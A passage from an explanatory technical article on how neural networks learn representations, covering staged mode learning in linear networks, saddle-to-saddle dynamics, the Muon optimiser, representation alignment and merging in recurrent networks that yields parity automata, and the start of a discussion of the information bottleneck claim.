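All pairs start equally far apart. By 2.5$\tau$, the squared distance between the canary and the oak has reached more than half of its final value, while the squared distance between the canary and the salmon has reached about an eighth of its own. The raw distance between the canary and the salmon only grows. But if a researcher divides the unsquared distances by the layer's average, the result for this pair falls from 1 to 0.52 at 2.5$\tau$ and then rises to 0.90 at 6$\tau$, which looks like a partial merger followed by a split.

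The network learns the broad distinction first because the members of each category share properties. If we delete "move" and "roots", each item has one property that all four items share and one of its own. The last three modes then all have strength 1, and all four items split at the same time. With four items in two equal pairs, the broad mode is stronger than the fine ones exactly when items share more properties within a pair than between pairs. Saxe and colleagues derived the same ordering for larger data sets in which properties pass down a branching tree with occasional mutations. They also described similarity structures in which an intermediate level has the largest singular values, so the network learns that level first. The theory therefore predicts that networks learn strong distinctions before weak ones, and whether the broad distinctions are stronger depends on the data.

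The staggered timing also produces temporary errors. The network's output for "a salmon can fly" is a sum over modes. By the end of training, the first two modes contribute 0.25 each and the canary-or-salmon mode contributes −0.5, for a total of zero. But the negative contribution develops late, so the output first rises to 0.38, at about 2.6$\tau$. Saxe and colleagues compare these errors to children's false beliefs, such as the belief that worms have bones.

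### What the hidden layer adds

A shallow network, with a single grid of weights from input to output, can learn exactly the same final function. But its modes grow as

$$b(t) = s\left(1-e^{-t/\tau}\right) + \epsilon\, e^{-t/\tau},$$

so every mode completes almost the same fraction of its growth at the same time. The time to come within $\epsilon$ of the final value is $\tau\ln(s/\epsilon)$, which is even slightly longer for stronger modes.

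The shallow network has no hidden layer, so a comparison with the two-layer network has to use the outputs. Throughout training, the squared distance between the shallow network's outputs for the canary and the oak is about twice that between its outputs for the canary and the salmon. In the two-layer network, this ratio is more than 50 at 2.5$\tau$ and then falls to 2. Both networks learn the same final function from the same data, so the hidden layer must cause the stages. Saxe and colleagues also proved that shallow networks never produce the temporary errors described above.

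The derivation assumed that the weights start out aligned with the modes, but random weights are not. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, analysed training with uncorrelated inputs, starting with small random weights in the first layer and zero weights in the second. The network's directions align with those of the data early in training, before its singular values or the loss have changed much. The assumption is therefore reasonable when the initial weights are small. The singular values grow after a delay proportional to $\ln(1/\rho)$, where $\rho$ sets the size of the initial weights. At time $t$ the network has learned the modes with singular values above about $\ln(1/\rho)/(2t)$, provided it has enough hidden units. They also found that when a very large network learns very many modes of similar strength, the separate steps blend into one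 continuous process, so a smooth loss curve does not rule out that the network learns the strongest modes first.

### From saddle to saddle in nonlinear networks

One objection is that linear networks are too simple, since a linear network of any depth can't solve XOR and practical networks are nonlinear. Saxe and colleagues first answered this by comparing their linear network with an earlier simulation of a nonlinear one. The nonlinear network's hidden representations also separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual items. The plots for the two networks are strikingly similar, but the comparison is only visual.

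The shape of the loss gives a better answer. In the four-item example, the total squared error is the sum of $(s-a)^2$ over the modes. It is 12 at the start, 5 once the network has learned the first mode, 2 after the second and 0 at the end. If $\epsilon$ is small enough, the loss stays near each of the first three values for a while because the network is close to a saddle. The learned modes have no error left to correct, and the others are still too weak to grow quickly.

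Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) showed in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* that many kinds of network have such resting points. Their results cover any layer that adds up the contributions of interchangeable units, which may be neurons, convolutional kernels (small filters that slide over an image) or attention heads (the parts of a language model that move information between words). If a narrow network has reached a point where its gradient is zero, a wider network can compute the same function with its own gradient also at zero, for example by splitting one unit's contribution between two copies. A wide network can therefore stall at the best solution available to a narrow one. They also proved that two units with identical weights receive identical gradients and stay identical, so the network behaves as if it had one unit fewer.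 (A later section explains how such units become different.) A path along which the network behaves as if it had two units can therefore lead from a one-unit saddle to a two-unit saddle.

It is harder to establish whether training actually follows such paths. Zhang and colleagues did so in detail for two cases, both with two layers and small initial weights. In the linear case, all the units grow together along the strongest direction in the data, then along the next strongest, as in the four-item example, so the data determine the order. In the quadratic case, where a unit's contribution depends on the square of its incoming weights, one unit outgrows the others, and which one depends partly on the random initial weights. The simplest version of this growth is the equation $dv/dt = v^2$, whose solution is $v(t) = 1/(1/v_0 - t)$. If two units start at 0.001 and 0.0009, the second is still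 at about 0.009 when the first reaches 1.

The two mechanisms lead to different predictions, and Zhang and colleagues' simulations matched them. Adding units hardly changed the loss curve of a linear network but shortened the plateaus of linear self-attention, a simplified attention layer that belongs to the quadratic case. When all the modes had the same strength, the linear network lost every plateau but the first, while linear self-attention kept its plateaus, though they were shorter. Larger random initial weights shortened the plateaus in both.

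Much of the general account remains unproved. The resting points and the paths between them exist in deep networks too, but the analysis of training covers only two-layer networks and is partly heuristic. For deep networks, Zhang and colleagues offer a conjecture supported by simulations. The account probably fails for tanh, a common smooth activation function. Early in training, a two-layer tanh network's weights concentrate on one direction, but this does not generally persist, and nothing guides the network to a one-unit saddle.

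The general account also uses "simple" differently, to describe a solution that few units are enough to express. For a ReLU network, this means a function with few kinks. In the linear network, each additional effective unit adds the next strongest mode, so when categories are nested, solutions that need fewer units also separate only the broader categories. No theorem guarantees that this holds in a nonlinear network.

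Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, proved a result for deep networks with smooth activation functions, including tanh, but only about the first escape from the saddle at zero. Suppose that the first $r$ layers start at a small scale $\varepsilon$ and the remaining layers at a scale of about 1. Let $\Gamma = \lVert \mathbb{E}[yx]\rVert$ be the length of the average product of target and input, which must not be zero. Up to constant factors, the escape time is then

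$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\ \text{ for } r=1, \qquad \frac{1}{\Gamma}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ \text{ for } r=2, \qquad \frac{1}{\Gamma}\,\varepsilon^{-(r-2)}\ \text{ for } r\ge 3 .$$

With four small layers, shrinking $\varepsilon$ tenfold makes the escape time a hundred times longer. The network's total depth affects only the constant factor. In experiments on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, Rawal and DeWeese set this constant using a single condition for each $r$, then closely predicted the escape times for other initial scales and for the other dataset.

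However, their networks had a single output, and the different features of the target left the first saddle together. This is consistent with the linear theory, because with one output the input-output correlation is a single vector, so there is only one mode to learn at this stage. The four-item example has seven outputs and four modes, and Rawal and DeWeese leave networks with several outputs as an open problem. Their theorem also doesn't cover later escapes, because by the end of the first one some weights are too large for the same analysis. A proof that deep nonlinear networks learn broad categories before fine ones would need to cover both several outputs and later escapes.

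### An optimiser that removes the race

If strong modes come first because they grow faster, then equalising the growth rates should remove the order. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) studies Muon, a popular optimiser (a rule for turning gradients into weight changes) that equalises these rates. DeepSeek used Muon to train its V4 language model. For each weight matrix, Muon takes the gradient, averaged over recent steps, and sets all its nonzero singular values to approximately 1, so every direction gets a step of about the same size, however strong it is in the data. Spectral gradient descent is an idealised version that sets these values to exactly 1 and does not average over steps.

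In a two-layer linear network that starts near zero and lined up with the modes, each layer's strength $c$ now grows at a constant rate until its mode is complete, which gives

$$a(t) = \min(t^2, s).$$

In the four-item example, the squared distances from canary to salmon and from canary to oak both equal $2t^2$ until $t=1$. The canary–salmon squared distance then stops at its final value of 2, while the canary–oak one keeps growing until it reaches its final value of 2.73 at $t = 1.32$. The broad distinction therefore no longer develops ahead of the fine one, and it finishes later. Dragutinović and colleagues credit this result largely to earlier work by Vasudeva and colleagues. Their own simulations, which started from small random weights, closely followed the calculated curves. They also proved a similar result for linear attention under stricter assumptions, where ordinary gradient descent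 learns one head at a time and the spectral version learns all heads at once.

In their first nonlinear experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to classify handwritten digits. Every training image also had one bright pixel whose position indicated the digit, so the network could use the digit's shape, the pixel or both. To see which feature it relied on, they tested it on images without the pixel and on images whose pixel indicated a different digit. Under stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch of examples, the network relied on the shape alone for much longer than under Muon. By the end of training, it relied mainly on the shape under SGD and mainly on the pixel under Muon. On images without the pixel, SGD did better if the pixel had been dim in training, and Muon did better if it had been bright, presumably because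 a bright pixel becomes the stronger feature and SGD then learns it first.

A second experiment tested whether the network found a structure common to several tasks. Seven input sources each had their own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and seven output channels each had their own final layer, but all shared one hidden layer. Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations of source and channel. SGD and spectral gradient descent both fitted these 14, but only the network trained with SGD gave correct answers for the other 35. Its hidden layer had a rank of about 4, the number of dimensions the task needs, while the one trained with spectral gradient descent had a much higher rank.

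The third experiment trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to count in a circle from 1 to 8 in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. When trained with SGD, the network could also count in steps of −2, which it had never seen, almost as well as in steps of 2, but it did so poorly when trained with Muon.

Dragutinović and colleagues changed the growth rates but kept the data and architecture fixed, which comes close to removing the proposed cause. They also report that forcing the network to learn its weights in a set order improved Muon's generalisation, but ordering the training data did not. This suggests that the order of learning matters. However, none of the three experiments used nested categories or tracked distances between representations. A direct test would train a nonlinear network on hierarchical data with both optimisers and compare the distances at equal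 loss, because the optimisers train at different speeds.

### How directions become parallel

The linear theory can also explain a kind of reorganisation. In the four-item example, the direction from salmon to canary is at right angles to the direction from rose to oak, so neither direction helps to distinguish the other pair. But categories can also cross instead of nesting, as when a network sees red and blue squares and red and blue circles. If the direction from circle to square is the same for both colours, a probe trained to recognise squares among red shapes can also recognise them among blue ones.

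Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, call this alignment abstraction. They measure it by $\alpha$, the cosine of the angle between the two directions. Three modes separate the four classes: shape, colour and their interaction, which groups red squares with blue circles. The interaction moves the square away from the circle one way for red shapes and the opposite way for blue ones. If $\nu$ is the strength of the interaction mode divided by that of the shape mode, then

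$$\alpha = \frac{1-\nu}{1+\nu}.$$

The two directions become parallel when the shape mode outgrows the interaction.

Yang and colleagues solved the whole trajectory by assuming that the output layer is always optimal for the current hidden layer. In their solution, $\nu$ ends at $\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}$, where $\nu_x$ and $\nu_y$ are the same ratio for the inputs and the targets. For example, with $\nu_x = 1$ and $\nu_y = 0.04$, $\nu$ ends at 0.2 and $\alpha$ at 0.67. Extra layers give the targets more influence, and with four hidden layers $\alpha$ ends at 0.86 on the same data.

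The modes again grow at different speeds on the way to this end point. If the shape mode is stronger in the data, it grows first, and $\alpha$ rises above its final value before the interaction mode has grown. Smaller initial weights bring the peak of $\alpha$ closer to 1, and the time $\alpha$ spends near that peak grows as $\ln(1/\kappa)$, where $\kappa$ is the initial scale of the weights. Directions that look perfectly parallel at one checkpoint may therefore drift apart later, or may stay parallel only because training stopped early.

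Yang and colleagues tested these predictions on small convolutional networks trained on images of coloured shapes. Over 20 seeds, the peak of $\alpha$ was lower with larger initial weights, and its final value was higher in deeper networks. These results agreed qualitatively with the theory, even though the networks broke most of its assumptions.

The same work shows where the objection to linear networks is correct. If the targets contain no interaction, a linear network always ends with parallel directions. Yang and colleagues analysed infinitely wide two-layer ReLU networks and found that their directions end up parallel only when $\nu_x$ is at most 1. When the interaction dominates the inputs, the two directions end up opposite. Networks with a smooth S-shaped activation function stayed much closer to the linear result.

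They also proved that the alignment is generally weaker just after either kind of activation function than just before it. When they switched off the activation function in one late layer of Gemma 4 E2B, a language model from Google, the alignment improved for all 18 bilingual concepts they measured, such as English versus Spanish, using 80 word pairs for each. Probes transferred at least as well as before for 17 of the concepts, but the average gain in accuracy was only about one percentage point.

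## Why would gradient descent merge inputs that share a target?

In the linear theory, two inputs move apart when a mode on which they differ grows, but this doesn't explain how a network learns XOR. In XOR, (0, 0) and (1, 1) share a target, as do (0, 1) and (1, 0), yet the inputs in each pair are further apart than any two inputs with different targets. A deep nonlinear network can still give each pair a single representation. Van Rossem and Saxe attribute such mergers to continuity, meaning that a small change in a representation causes only a small change in the output.

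Suppose that a robin and a canary both have the target "bird", and that the network already gets the robin right. Gradient descent can correct the canary by changing the later layers so that they give the right output for the canary's current representation. It can also change the earlier layers so that the canary's representation moves towards the robin's, where the output is already right. It normally does some of both, so the two representations move closer together. When two inputs have the same representation but different targets, the later layers can't give them different outputs, so the representations have to separate before the network can fit the data.

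### Two inputs and a smooth network

To put this into equations, van Rossem and Saxe divide the network at a hidden layer into an encoder, which turns an input into a representation, and a decoder, which turns the representation into an output. The theory assumes that both are smooth functions and that the network is flexible enough to adjust them freely. A smooth function is approximately linear over short distances, so if two representations are near each other, we can replace the encoder and decoder with linear approximations around the midpoint, with slopes $D_h$ and $D_y$.

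Let $\Delta x$ be the difference between the two inputs and $\Delta y$ the difference between their targets. The difference between their representations is $dh = D_h\Delta x$, and the difference between the network's outputs is $dy = D_y\,dh$. The main modelling step is to apply gradient descent to the slopes themselves, although a real network adjusts weights. Everything about the architecture then disappears into two unknown learning rates, $1/\tau_h$ for the encoder and $1/\tau_y$ for the decoder, which researchers have to fit to data. If the two representations also move only directly towards or away from each other, three numbers describe the whole process:

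$$\frac{d\lVert dh\rVert^2}{dt} = -\frac{\lVert\Delta x\rVert^2}{\tau_h}\,w,$$

$$\frac{d\lVert dy\rVert^2}{dt} = -w\left(\frac{\lVert dh\rVert^2}{\tau_y} + \frac{\lVert\Delta x\rVert^2}{\tau_h}\frac{\lVert dy\rVert^2}{\lVert dh\rVert^2}\right),$$

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\frac{\lVert dh\rVert^2}{2\tau_y}\left(3w - \lVert dy\rVert^2 + \lVert\Delta y\rVert^2\right) - \frac{\lVert\Delta x\rVert^2}{2\tau_h}\frac{(\lVert dy\rVert^2 + w)\,w}{\lVert dh\rVert^2}.$$

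The third number, $w = \lVert dy\rVert^2 - dy\cdot\Delta y$, determines whether the representations move apart or approach each other. With a single output, $w$ is negative when the outputs differ in the right direction but by too little, and the representations move apart. When the outputs differ by too much, $w$ is positive and the representations approach each other. If two inputs have the same target, any difference between their outputs is too much, so their representations can only approach each other.

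These equations are the same as those of a two-layer linear network, but here they describe the network only near two points, and it may be highly nonlinear elsewhere. With a single pair, the network also has only one difference to learn, so there are no separate modes to learn at different speeds.

### Where a pair ends up

The final distance follows from a quantity that stays constant during training. Call $p = \lVert dh\rVert^2/\lVert\Delta x\rVert^2$ the encoder's gain and $q = \lVert dy\rVert^2/\lVert dh\rVert^2$ the decoder's gain. The first two equations imply that $p$ changes at the rate $-w/\tau_h$ and $q$ at the rate $-w/\tau_y$, so $\tau_h p - \tau_y q$ never changes. Training stops when the difference between the outputs equals the difference between the targets, which means that $pq\lVert\Delta x\rVert^2 = \lVert\Delta y\rVert^2$. Solving these two conditions for the squared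 distance gives van Rossem and Saxe's formula:

$$\lVert dh(\infty)\rVert^2 = \tfrac12 A_{\text{high}} + \sqrt{\tfrac14 A_{\text{high}}^2 + A_{\text{low}}^2},$$

$$A_{\text{high}} = \left(p(0) - \frac{\tau_y}{\tau_h}\,q(0)\right)\lVert\Delta x\rVert^2, \qquad A_{\text{low}} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau_y}{\tau_h}}\,\lVert\Delta x\rVert\,\lVert\Delta y\rVert .$$

$A_{\text{high}}$ depends on the random initial weights and $A_{\text{low}}$ on the data. When the initial weights are small, $A_{\text{high}}$ is close to zero and the data largely determine the result.

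With equal learning rates, inputs one unit apart, and starting gains of 0.01 for the encoder and 0.04 for the decoder, the decoder's gain exceeds the encoder's by 0.03 throughout training. If the targets are the same, the product of the gains has to reach zero, and the encoder's gain reaches zero first. The table also shows the result of swapping the starting gains.

| Starting gains (encoder, decoder) | Targets | Final squared distance | Final decoder gain |
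|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.04 | same | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.01, 0.04 | one unit apart | 0.985 | 1.015 |
| 0.04, 0.01 | same | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.04, 0.01 | one unit apart | 1.015 | 0.985 |

After the swap, the same-target pair stops at a squared distance of 0.03. The decoder's gain reaches zero before the distance does, so the two outputs agree despite the remaining difference, and training stops moving the representations closer. Small initial weights therefore don't guarantee a full merger, but they limit the remaining distance, because $A_{\text{high}}$ can't exceed the starting squared distance.

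*Get rich quick* supports the idea that the balance between early and late layers matters. It derives a conserved quantity of the same kind, the difference between the squared sizes of the two layers' weights, each multiplied by the other layer's learning rate. In one experiment, a wide two-layer ReLU network learned from data that a narrow one had generated. The directions of the wide network's units lined up with those of the narrow network's units when the weights were small overall but larger in the second layer, and did not line up at all when the weights were larger in the first layer. Because the experiment measured the directions of units rather than distances between inputs, it supports the principle but not the exact figures in the table.

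Merging is much slower than splitting when the weights are small. With the original gains, and outputs that initially differ in the right direction, the network learns 99% of the output difference for the pair with different targets after about $8\tau$. By then, the squared distance of the same-target pair has fallen only from 0.01 to 0.007, and it is still about 0.0004 at $100\tau$. This pair merges slowly because the pull between its representations is proportional to the difference between its outputs, which is already tiny. If training stops as soon as the loss looks flat, a merger the theory predicts may be far from complete.

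### Tests on feedforward networks

Van Rossem and Saxe first trained networks on two examples, with inputs −1 and −0.5 and targets 0.6 and 1.6. Their standard network had 20 hidden layers of 500 units each and used leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero. They also tried convolutional layers, connections that skip layers, fewer layers, narrower layers, dropout (randomly switching units off during training) and several other activation functions. After they fitted the two learning rates, the theory closely matched the curves for all three variables in every network.

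Two adjustable constants might fit almost any simple curve, so the researchers also fitted four altered versions of the equations. The fitting error for the standard network was 0.92 with the original equations and between 2.99 and 16.61 with the altered ones. For the test on unseen distances, described earlier, they fitted the learning rates at an input distance of 0.5 and a target distance of 1, then predicted the results for input distances up to 1.5 and target distances down to 0. They discarded runs that did not converge.

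For XOR, they reused the learning rates from the two-example experiments without refitting them. The predicted distances matched those in the 20-layer network at several initial weight scales. The two-layer network merged only one pair because its single hidden layer cannot merge both pairs and still keep them apart. Before the activation function, each hidden unit computes a weighted sum plus a constant, so its values for (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same total as its values for (0, 1) and (1, 0). Leaky ReLU never gives two different values the same output, so merging both pairs would require one value, $a$, for the first two inputs and one value, $b$, for the other two. Then $2a = 2b$, and all four inputs would have the same representation. The theory's central assumption, that the encoder can be any smooth function, therefore fails for this network.

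Another task used tiny images of a blurred spot. An extra input specified whether the network should report the spot's horizontal or vertical position, so the other was irrelevant. The theory predicts that representations merge along the irrelevant direction when the initial weights are small. They did so in a five-layer tanh network, leaving one line of representations for each version of the task, while large initial weights preserved the full two-dimensional arrangement. The formula also predicts that the two lines merge with each other, since every point on one line shares its target with a point on the other. This happened only when van Rossem and Saxe made the initial weights even smaller. They attribute the delay to the larger difference between inputs from the two versions.

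The MNIST digits are a harder test because thousands of images influence one another. Van Rossem and Saxe trained a network with four hidden layers 50 times and averaged the distances between 100 images. These averages had a correlation of 0.703 with the theory's predictions. Without the pairs showing the same digit, the correlation dropped to 0.512, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation. The usual coding puts the targets of any two different digits equally far apart, so the lower figure mainly reflects whether images that look less alike end up further apart. Applying a two-point formula to every pair can give impossible results, with A close to B and B close to C but A far from C, so Van Rossem and Saxe corrected the predictions in a way they call somewhat arbitrary.

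In the 20-layer network, the theory was accurate only in the second half. The linear approximation needs representations to start close together, and when the initial weights are small, each layer brings them closer. If every layer multiplied the squared distance by 0.8, for example, only 11% of it would remain after ten layers. Within the second half, the fitted learning rates changed with depth roughly as expected, with the encoder's rate higher and the decoder's lower at later cuts.

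The choice of optimiser affects how representations change during training more than how they are finally arranged. Van Rossem and Saxe repeated the experiments with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. The theory then described the course of training poorly, but it still predicted the final arrangements in the XOR, spot and digit tasks well.

### Extracting an automaton from a recurrent network

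A merger has larger consequences in a recurrent network because the same hidden layer processes every later symbol. In the parity study from the opening section, van Rossem and Saxe trained one recurrent layer of 100 ReLU units on all 2,046 strings of one to ten symbols, with small initial weights and no weight decay.

They described the network at each epoch as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states, an output for each state, and a rule that gives the next state for each symbol. Parity needs only two states, one for an even number of 1s so far and one for an odd number. Reading a 1 switches the state, and reading a 0 leaves it unchanged.

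To extract the automaton, they ran the training strings through the network and recorded the hidden vector after each one. They treated vectors closer together than 1% of the standard deviation of the representations as one state. They then followed where each state went after a 0 and after a 1, and read its output from the network's output layer. Early in training, the small random weights produced only a few states, with arbitrary outputs. The tree formed next, with a separate branch for every string, and then states merged.

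If all the representations shrink together, a distance cut-off can count some as merged when they aren't. Van Rossem and Saxe therefore tracked the average distance between representations and found that it never fell during training, so overall shrinkage can't explain the decline in the number of states.

In automata theory, as *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, two strings are equivalent, and can safely share a state, when every possible continuation leads to the same decision for both. For example, the strings 1 and 10110 both contain an odd number of ones, so appending the same symbols to both always leaves them with the same parity. A network that computes parity can therefore represent both strings with the same state without making errors on any continuation.

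Mergers of this kind explain how a network trained on strings of up to ten symbols can give correct answers for strings of 10,000. If every ten-symbol string shares its state with some shorter string, the network has already learned the right output for both a 0 and a 1 from that state. An eleventh symbol therefore leads to a state that the network reached in training and that has a correct output, and the same is true of each later symbol. In a tree, where every string has its own state, an eleventh symbol leads to a hidden vector that the network has never had to handle, so its output may be wrong.

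*Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) proposes that larger recurrent models fail on long sequences for a similar reason, because they reach hidden states that training did not explore. A network that has become a finite automaton never leaves the states it has explored.

The automaton that van Rossem and Saxe extracted at the end of training still had far more than two states. A standard algorithm that combines states with identical behaviour reduced it to the two-state parity machine, so the extra states were redundant.

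### The merger condition

The recurrent version of the theory needs two changes. Symbols are discrete, so there is no smooth path from one string to another, and van Rossem and Saxe let the two hidden vectors move freely instead of using an encoder with a slope. A hidden vector also has to serve every continuation of its string. If $N$ continuations in the training data follow both strings, the theory has $N$ decoders, one for each. The formula for the final distance stays the same, with

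$$A_{\text{high}} = \lVert dh(0)\rVert^2 - \frac{N\tau_y}{\tau_h}\left\langle\frac{\lVert dy_i(0)\rVert^2}{\lVert dh(0)\rVert^2}\right\rangle, \qquad A_{\text{low}} = \sqrt{\frac{N\tau_y}{\tau_h}\left\langle\lVert \Delta y_i\rVert^2\right\rangle},$$

where the angle brackets denote an average over the continuations. Two strings merge fully when $A_{\text{low}} = 0$ and $A_{\text{high}} < 0$. The first requirement means that their targets agree after every continuation in the training data. The second means that the decoders' combined initial gain outweighs the initial distance, as in the first row of the earlier table.

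Van Rossem and Saxe then made a rough estimate of how the initial values depend on the weights. Let $G$ be the factor by which the recurrent layer shrinks distances at each step before training, which is less than 1 for small weights. If $m$ is the length of the shorter string and $n$ the length of the shortest continuation, the second requirement becomes

$$C < N\,G^{\,n-m},$$

where $C$ is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture. Mergers should therefore need enough data, small enough initial weights and long enough strings.

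The rule that longer strings merge first depends on the layer shrinking distances strongly at the start, because longer strings have fewer continuations within the ten-symbol limit. Two strings of three symbols share 255 continuations, counting the empty one, while two strings of eight symbols share only 7. With $G = 0.1$ and $n = 0$, the right-hand side rises from 255,000 for the three-symbol strings to 700 million for the eight-symbol strings, so the longer strings merge more easily. With $G = 0.8$ it would fall from about 500 to about 40. In the experiment, which used very small weights, pairs that agreed on all future outputs began to merge only when the shorter string exceeded a certain length.

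All 103,460 merged pairs agreed on every future output, as the condition requires. This rules out mergers between strings with different targets, but the result would look much the same if something else had caused the mergers that did happen. Once the network fits the training data, two strings with the same hidden vector must have the same outputs, so merging strings with different targets would have caused errors. The count also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the pairs are not independent and 100 strings that share one state already account for 4,950 of them.

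Van Rossem and Saxe's experiments on training set size and initial weight scale test the theory better. Every network they report fitted its training data. With little data or large initial weights, the networks kept a separate state for nearly every string and scored about 50%, which is chance, on strings of 100 symbols. With more data and smaller initial weights, accuracy jumped to 100% across a sharp boundary, and the number of states fell in the same region.

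Fitting the training data was therefore not enough to cause the mergers. The theory correctly predicted which changes would help, but not where the boundary would lie, because $C$ is unknown. The comparison between weight scales also has the same weakness as the one for XOR.

The condition also leaves out the size of the training steps, because the theory treats them as infinitely small. *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization* (2026) shows that, in a linear recurrent network trained to predict the next item in a sequence, sufficiently large learning rates led to solutions that fitted the training data but did worse on longer sequences than the solutions found with smaller rates. A linear network can't compute parity, so this result doesn't test the merger condition directly, but it shows that data and initial weights don't always determine whether a recurrent network will generalise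 to longer sequences.

### Why pairs first move apart

The theory described so far does not fully explain the tree. It predicts that two strings with the same future targets will approach each other steadily, but in the experiment many such pairs moved apart before they merged.

Van Rossem and Saxe attribute this to differences in learning speed. The network applies its recurrent layer six times to compute the hidden vector of a six-symbol string, but only three times for a three-symbol string. A change to the layer's weights therefore affects the longer string's vector more often, so that vector's effective learning rate should be roughly twice as high.

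A simplified case shows the consequence. Suppose that both hidden vectors are single numbers that start at 0, that the output simply equals the hidden value, and that both targets are 1. If the longer string learns at rate 2 and the shorter one at rate 1, their values are

$$h_{\text{long}} = 1 - e^{-2t}, \qquad h_{\text{short}} = 1 - e^{-t}.$$

The gap between the two strings grows from 0 to 0.25 at $t = 0.69$, then shrinks to 0.007 by $t = 5$, because both move in the same direction but one arrives sooner.

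The original equations miss this effect because they are always centred on the pair's midpoint. Van Rossem and Saxe replaced the moving midpoint with a fixed one and also let the decoder learn, which gave a system of nine variables. In its numerical solutions, pairs with the same future targets first separated and then merged if their learning rates differed, while pairs with different targets only separated. With equal learning rates, the initial separation disappeared.

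If this explanation is right, pairs with a large difference in length should separate first more often, and they did. Van Rossem and Saxe also counted how many pairs were further apart than the cut-off at each epoch, and found that agreeing pairs that had separated earlier could account for the whole later drop in the number of states. However, they did not change the learning speeds of individual strings while keeping everything else fixed, so the evidence for this cause is a correlation across pairs.

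### What a theory of pairs leaves out

Both versions of the theory treat a network as a collection of pairs that interact only when they are close. They ignore how a third input affects a pair, and they assume that the encoder and decoder can change independently, even in a recurrent network, where they share weights. But the linear approximation held up reasonably well in the parity task. For pairs that eventually merged, the linear part of the output map stayed at least ten times as large as the next correction on average, even while the pairs were moving apart.

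The theory does not explain why so many eligible pairs stay separate. Even among strings above the length threshold, some pairs that agreed on all future outputs never merged. Van Rossem and Saxe suggest that the representations of these pairs may never have come close enough to interact. If so, a full theory would have to predict which pairs come that close, and that depends on how all the other representations move.

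The equations contain no noise or weight decay, either of which might also merge representations. The parity experiment had no weight decay, but it used random batches of 128 strings, so its training steps were noisy. The theory shows that representations can merge without noise, but noise may still have contributed to the merger in this experiment.

The pattern seems fairly general within recurrent networks. Van Rossem and Saxe found similar results with tanh units and with tasks they generated from random automata of up to seven states. Adding a sudden jump to the output function, which breaks the assumption of continuity, made training noisier but didn't change the overall pattern. They suggest the theory needs nearby representations to have similar outputs only on average.

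### The transformer exception

Transformers fit the account less well. They have no recurrent layer to carry one hidden state from symbol to symbol, so two inputs whose representations merge do not then share all later computation. Van Rossem and Saxe trained a one-layer transformer on modular subtraction, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face, and counted the distinct vectors in different parts of the network. In the attention matrix, which controls how much each position draws on the others, the count rose and then fell, much as in the recurrent network. They found no clear mergers in the hidden states, and on modular addition the number of distinct hidden states kept rising.

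These counts depend on the cut-off. Van Rossem and Saxe set it at 1.25 times the largest distance before training, and report that a much larger or smaller value gave either one state or the maximum number at every epoch. A different measure could therefore lead to a different conclusion about the hidden states.

A transformer that writes out intermediate steps is closer to a recurrent network, because it can read its own earlier results. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) examines such models on tasks that require tracking a state. Prompts activated largely the same neurons when they led to the same state, and different neurons when they led to different states. This is evidence of shared states in trained models, but the overlap does not show that the representations were once separate and then merged.

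There is more direct evidence of mergers in the last layer. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small transformers on 800 inputs that each had a colour, a shape and a unique identifying number. The target was one of eight combinations, such as "red circle". At epoch 30, the representations were grouped by shared attributes, so a red circle was closer to a red square than to a blue star. By epoch 10,000, the networks, especially the larger ones, had moved towards neural collapse, where each target has a single representation and these representations are equally far apart. The transformer exception therefore doesn't mean that hidden states in transformers never merge.

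The late stage also conflicts with part of the two-point formula. For small initial weights, the formula predicts a final squared distance proportional to both the input distance and the target distance, so a red circle should stay closer to a red square than to a blue star. In the larger transformers, this difference appeared early and then faded. The comparison is imperfect because Zhao and colleagues used cross-entropy, a loss based on the probability the network gives to the correct answer, while the formula assumes squared error.

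Zhao and colleagues reproduced both stages in a much simpler model that has no attention, averages its inputs into one vector and rescales that vector to length 1. When they removed the rescaling, the representations stayed grouped by shared attributes and the equal distances never appeared. A theory that leaves out the architecture could not have predicted this difference.

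## Do noise and weight decay merge representations?

In van Rossem and Saxe's theory, representations merge because gradient descent is correcting errors, so they stop moving closer together once the outputs are right. Other accounts attribute mergers to factors that still act after that point, such as random variation in the training steps, step size, or weight decay.

### The information bottleneck claim

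The best-known account that relies on noise comes from Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*. They trained small tanh networks, whose layers narrowed from 12 units to 2, to sort 4,096 equally likely input patterns into two classes. They then measured the mutual information between the input $X$ and a layer $T$, which is the number of bits that the layer's activity reveals about the input. To calculate it, they divided each unit's range, from −1 to 1, into 30 equal bins. Each input then has a single binned vector, and the formula reduces to

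$$I(X;T) = -\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t ,$$

where $p_t$ is the fraction of inputs with the binned vector $t$. If all 4,096 inputs have different vectors, the layer holds 12 bits. If half of them share one vector and half share another, it holds 1 bit. A fall in this number, which Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called compression, means that inputs with different binned vectors have come to share one.

They saw two phases in training. The layers first gained information about the labels as the network fitted the data. Then, for most of the remaining epochs, they slowly lost information about the input. The variation in the SGD gradient from batch to batch was small compared with the average gradient in the first phase and much larger than it in the second, when the weights moved almost at random.

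Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed that the random motion caused the compression. They argued that this motion would spread the weights over the many solutions with a small training error, which favours layers that discard as much about the input as the task allows. They also believed that compression largely explains why deep networks do not overfit. If their proposal is right, the compression should disappear without the gradient noise.

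### Removing the noise

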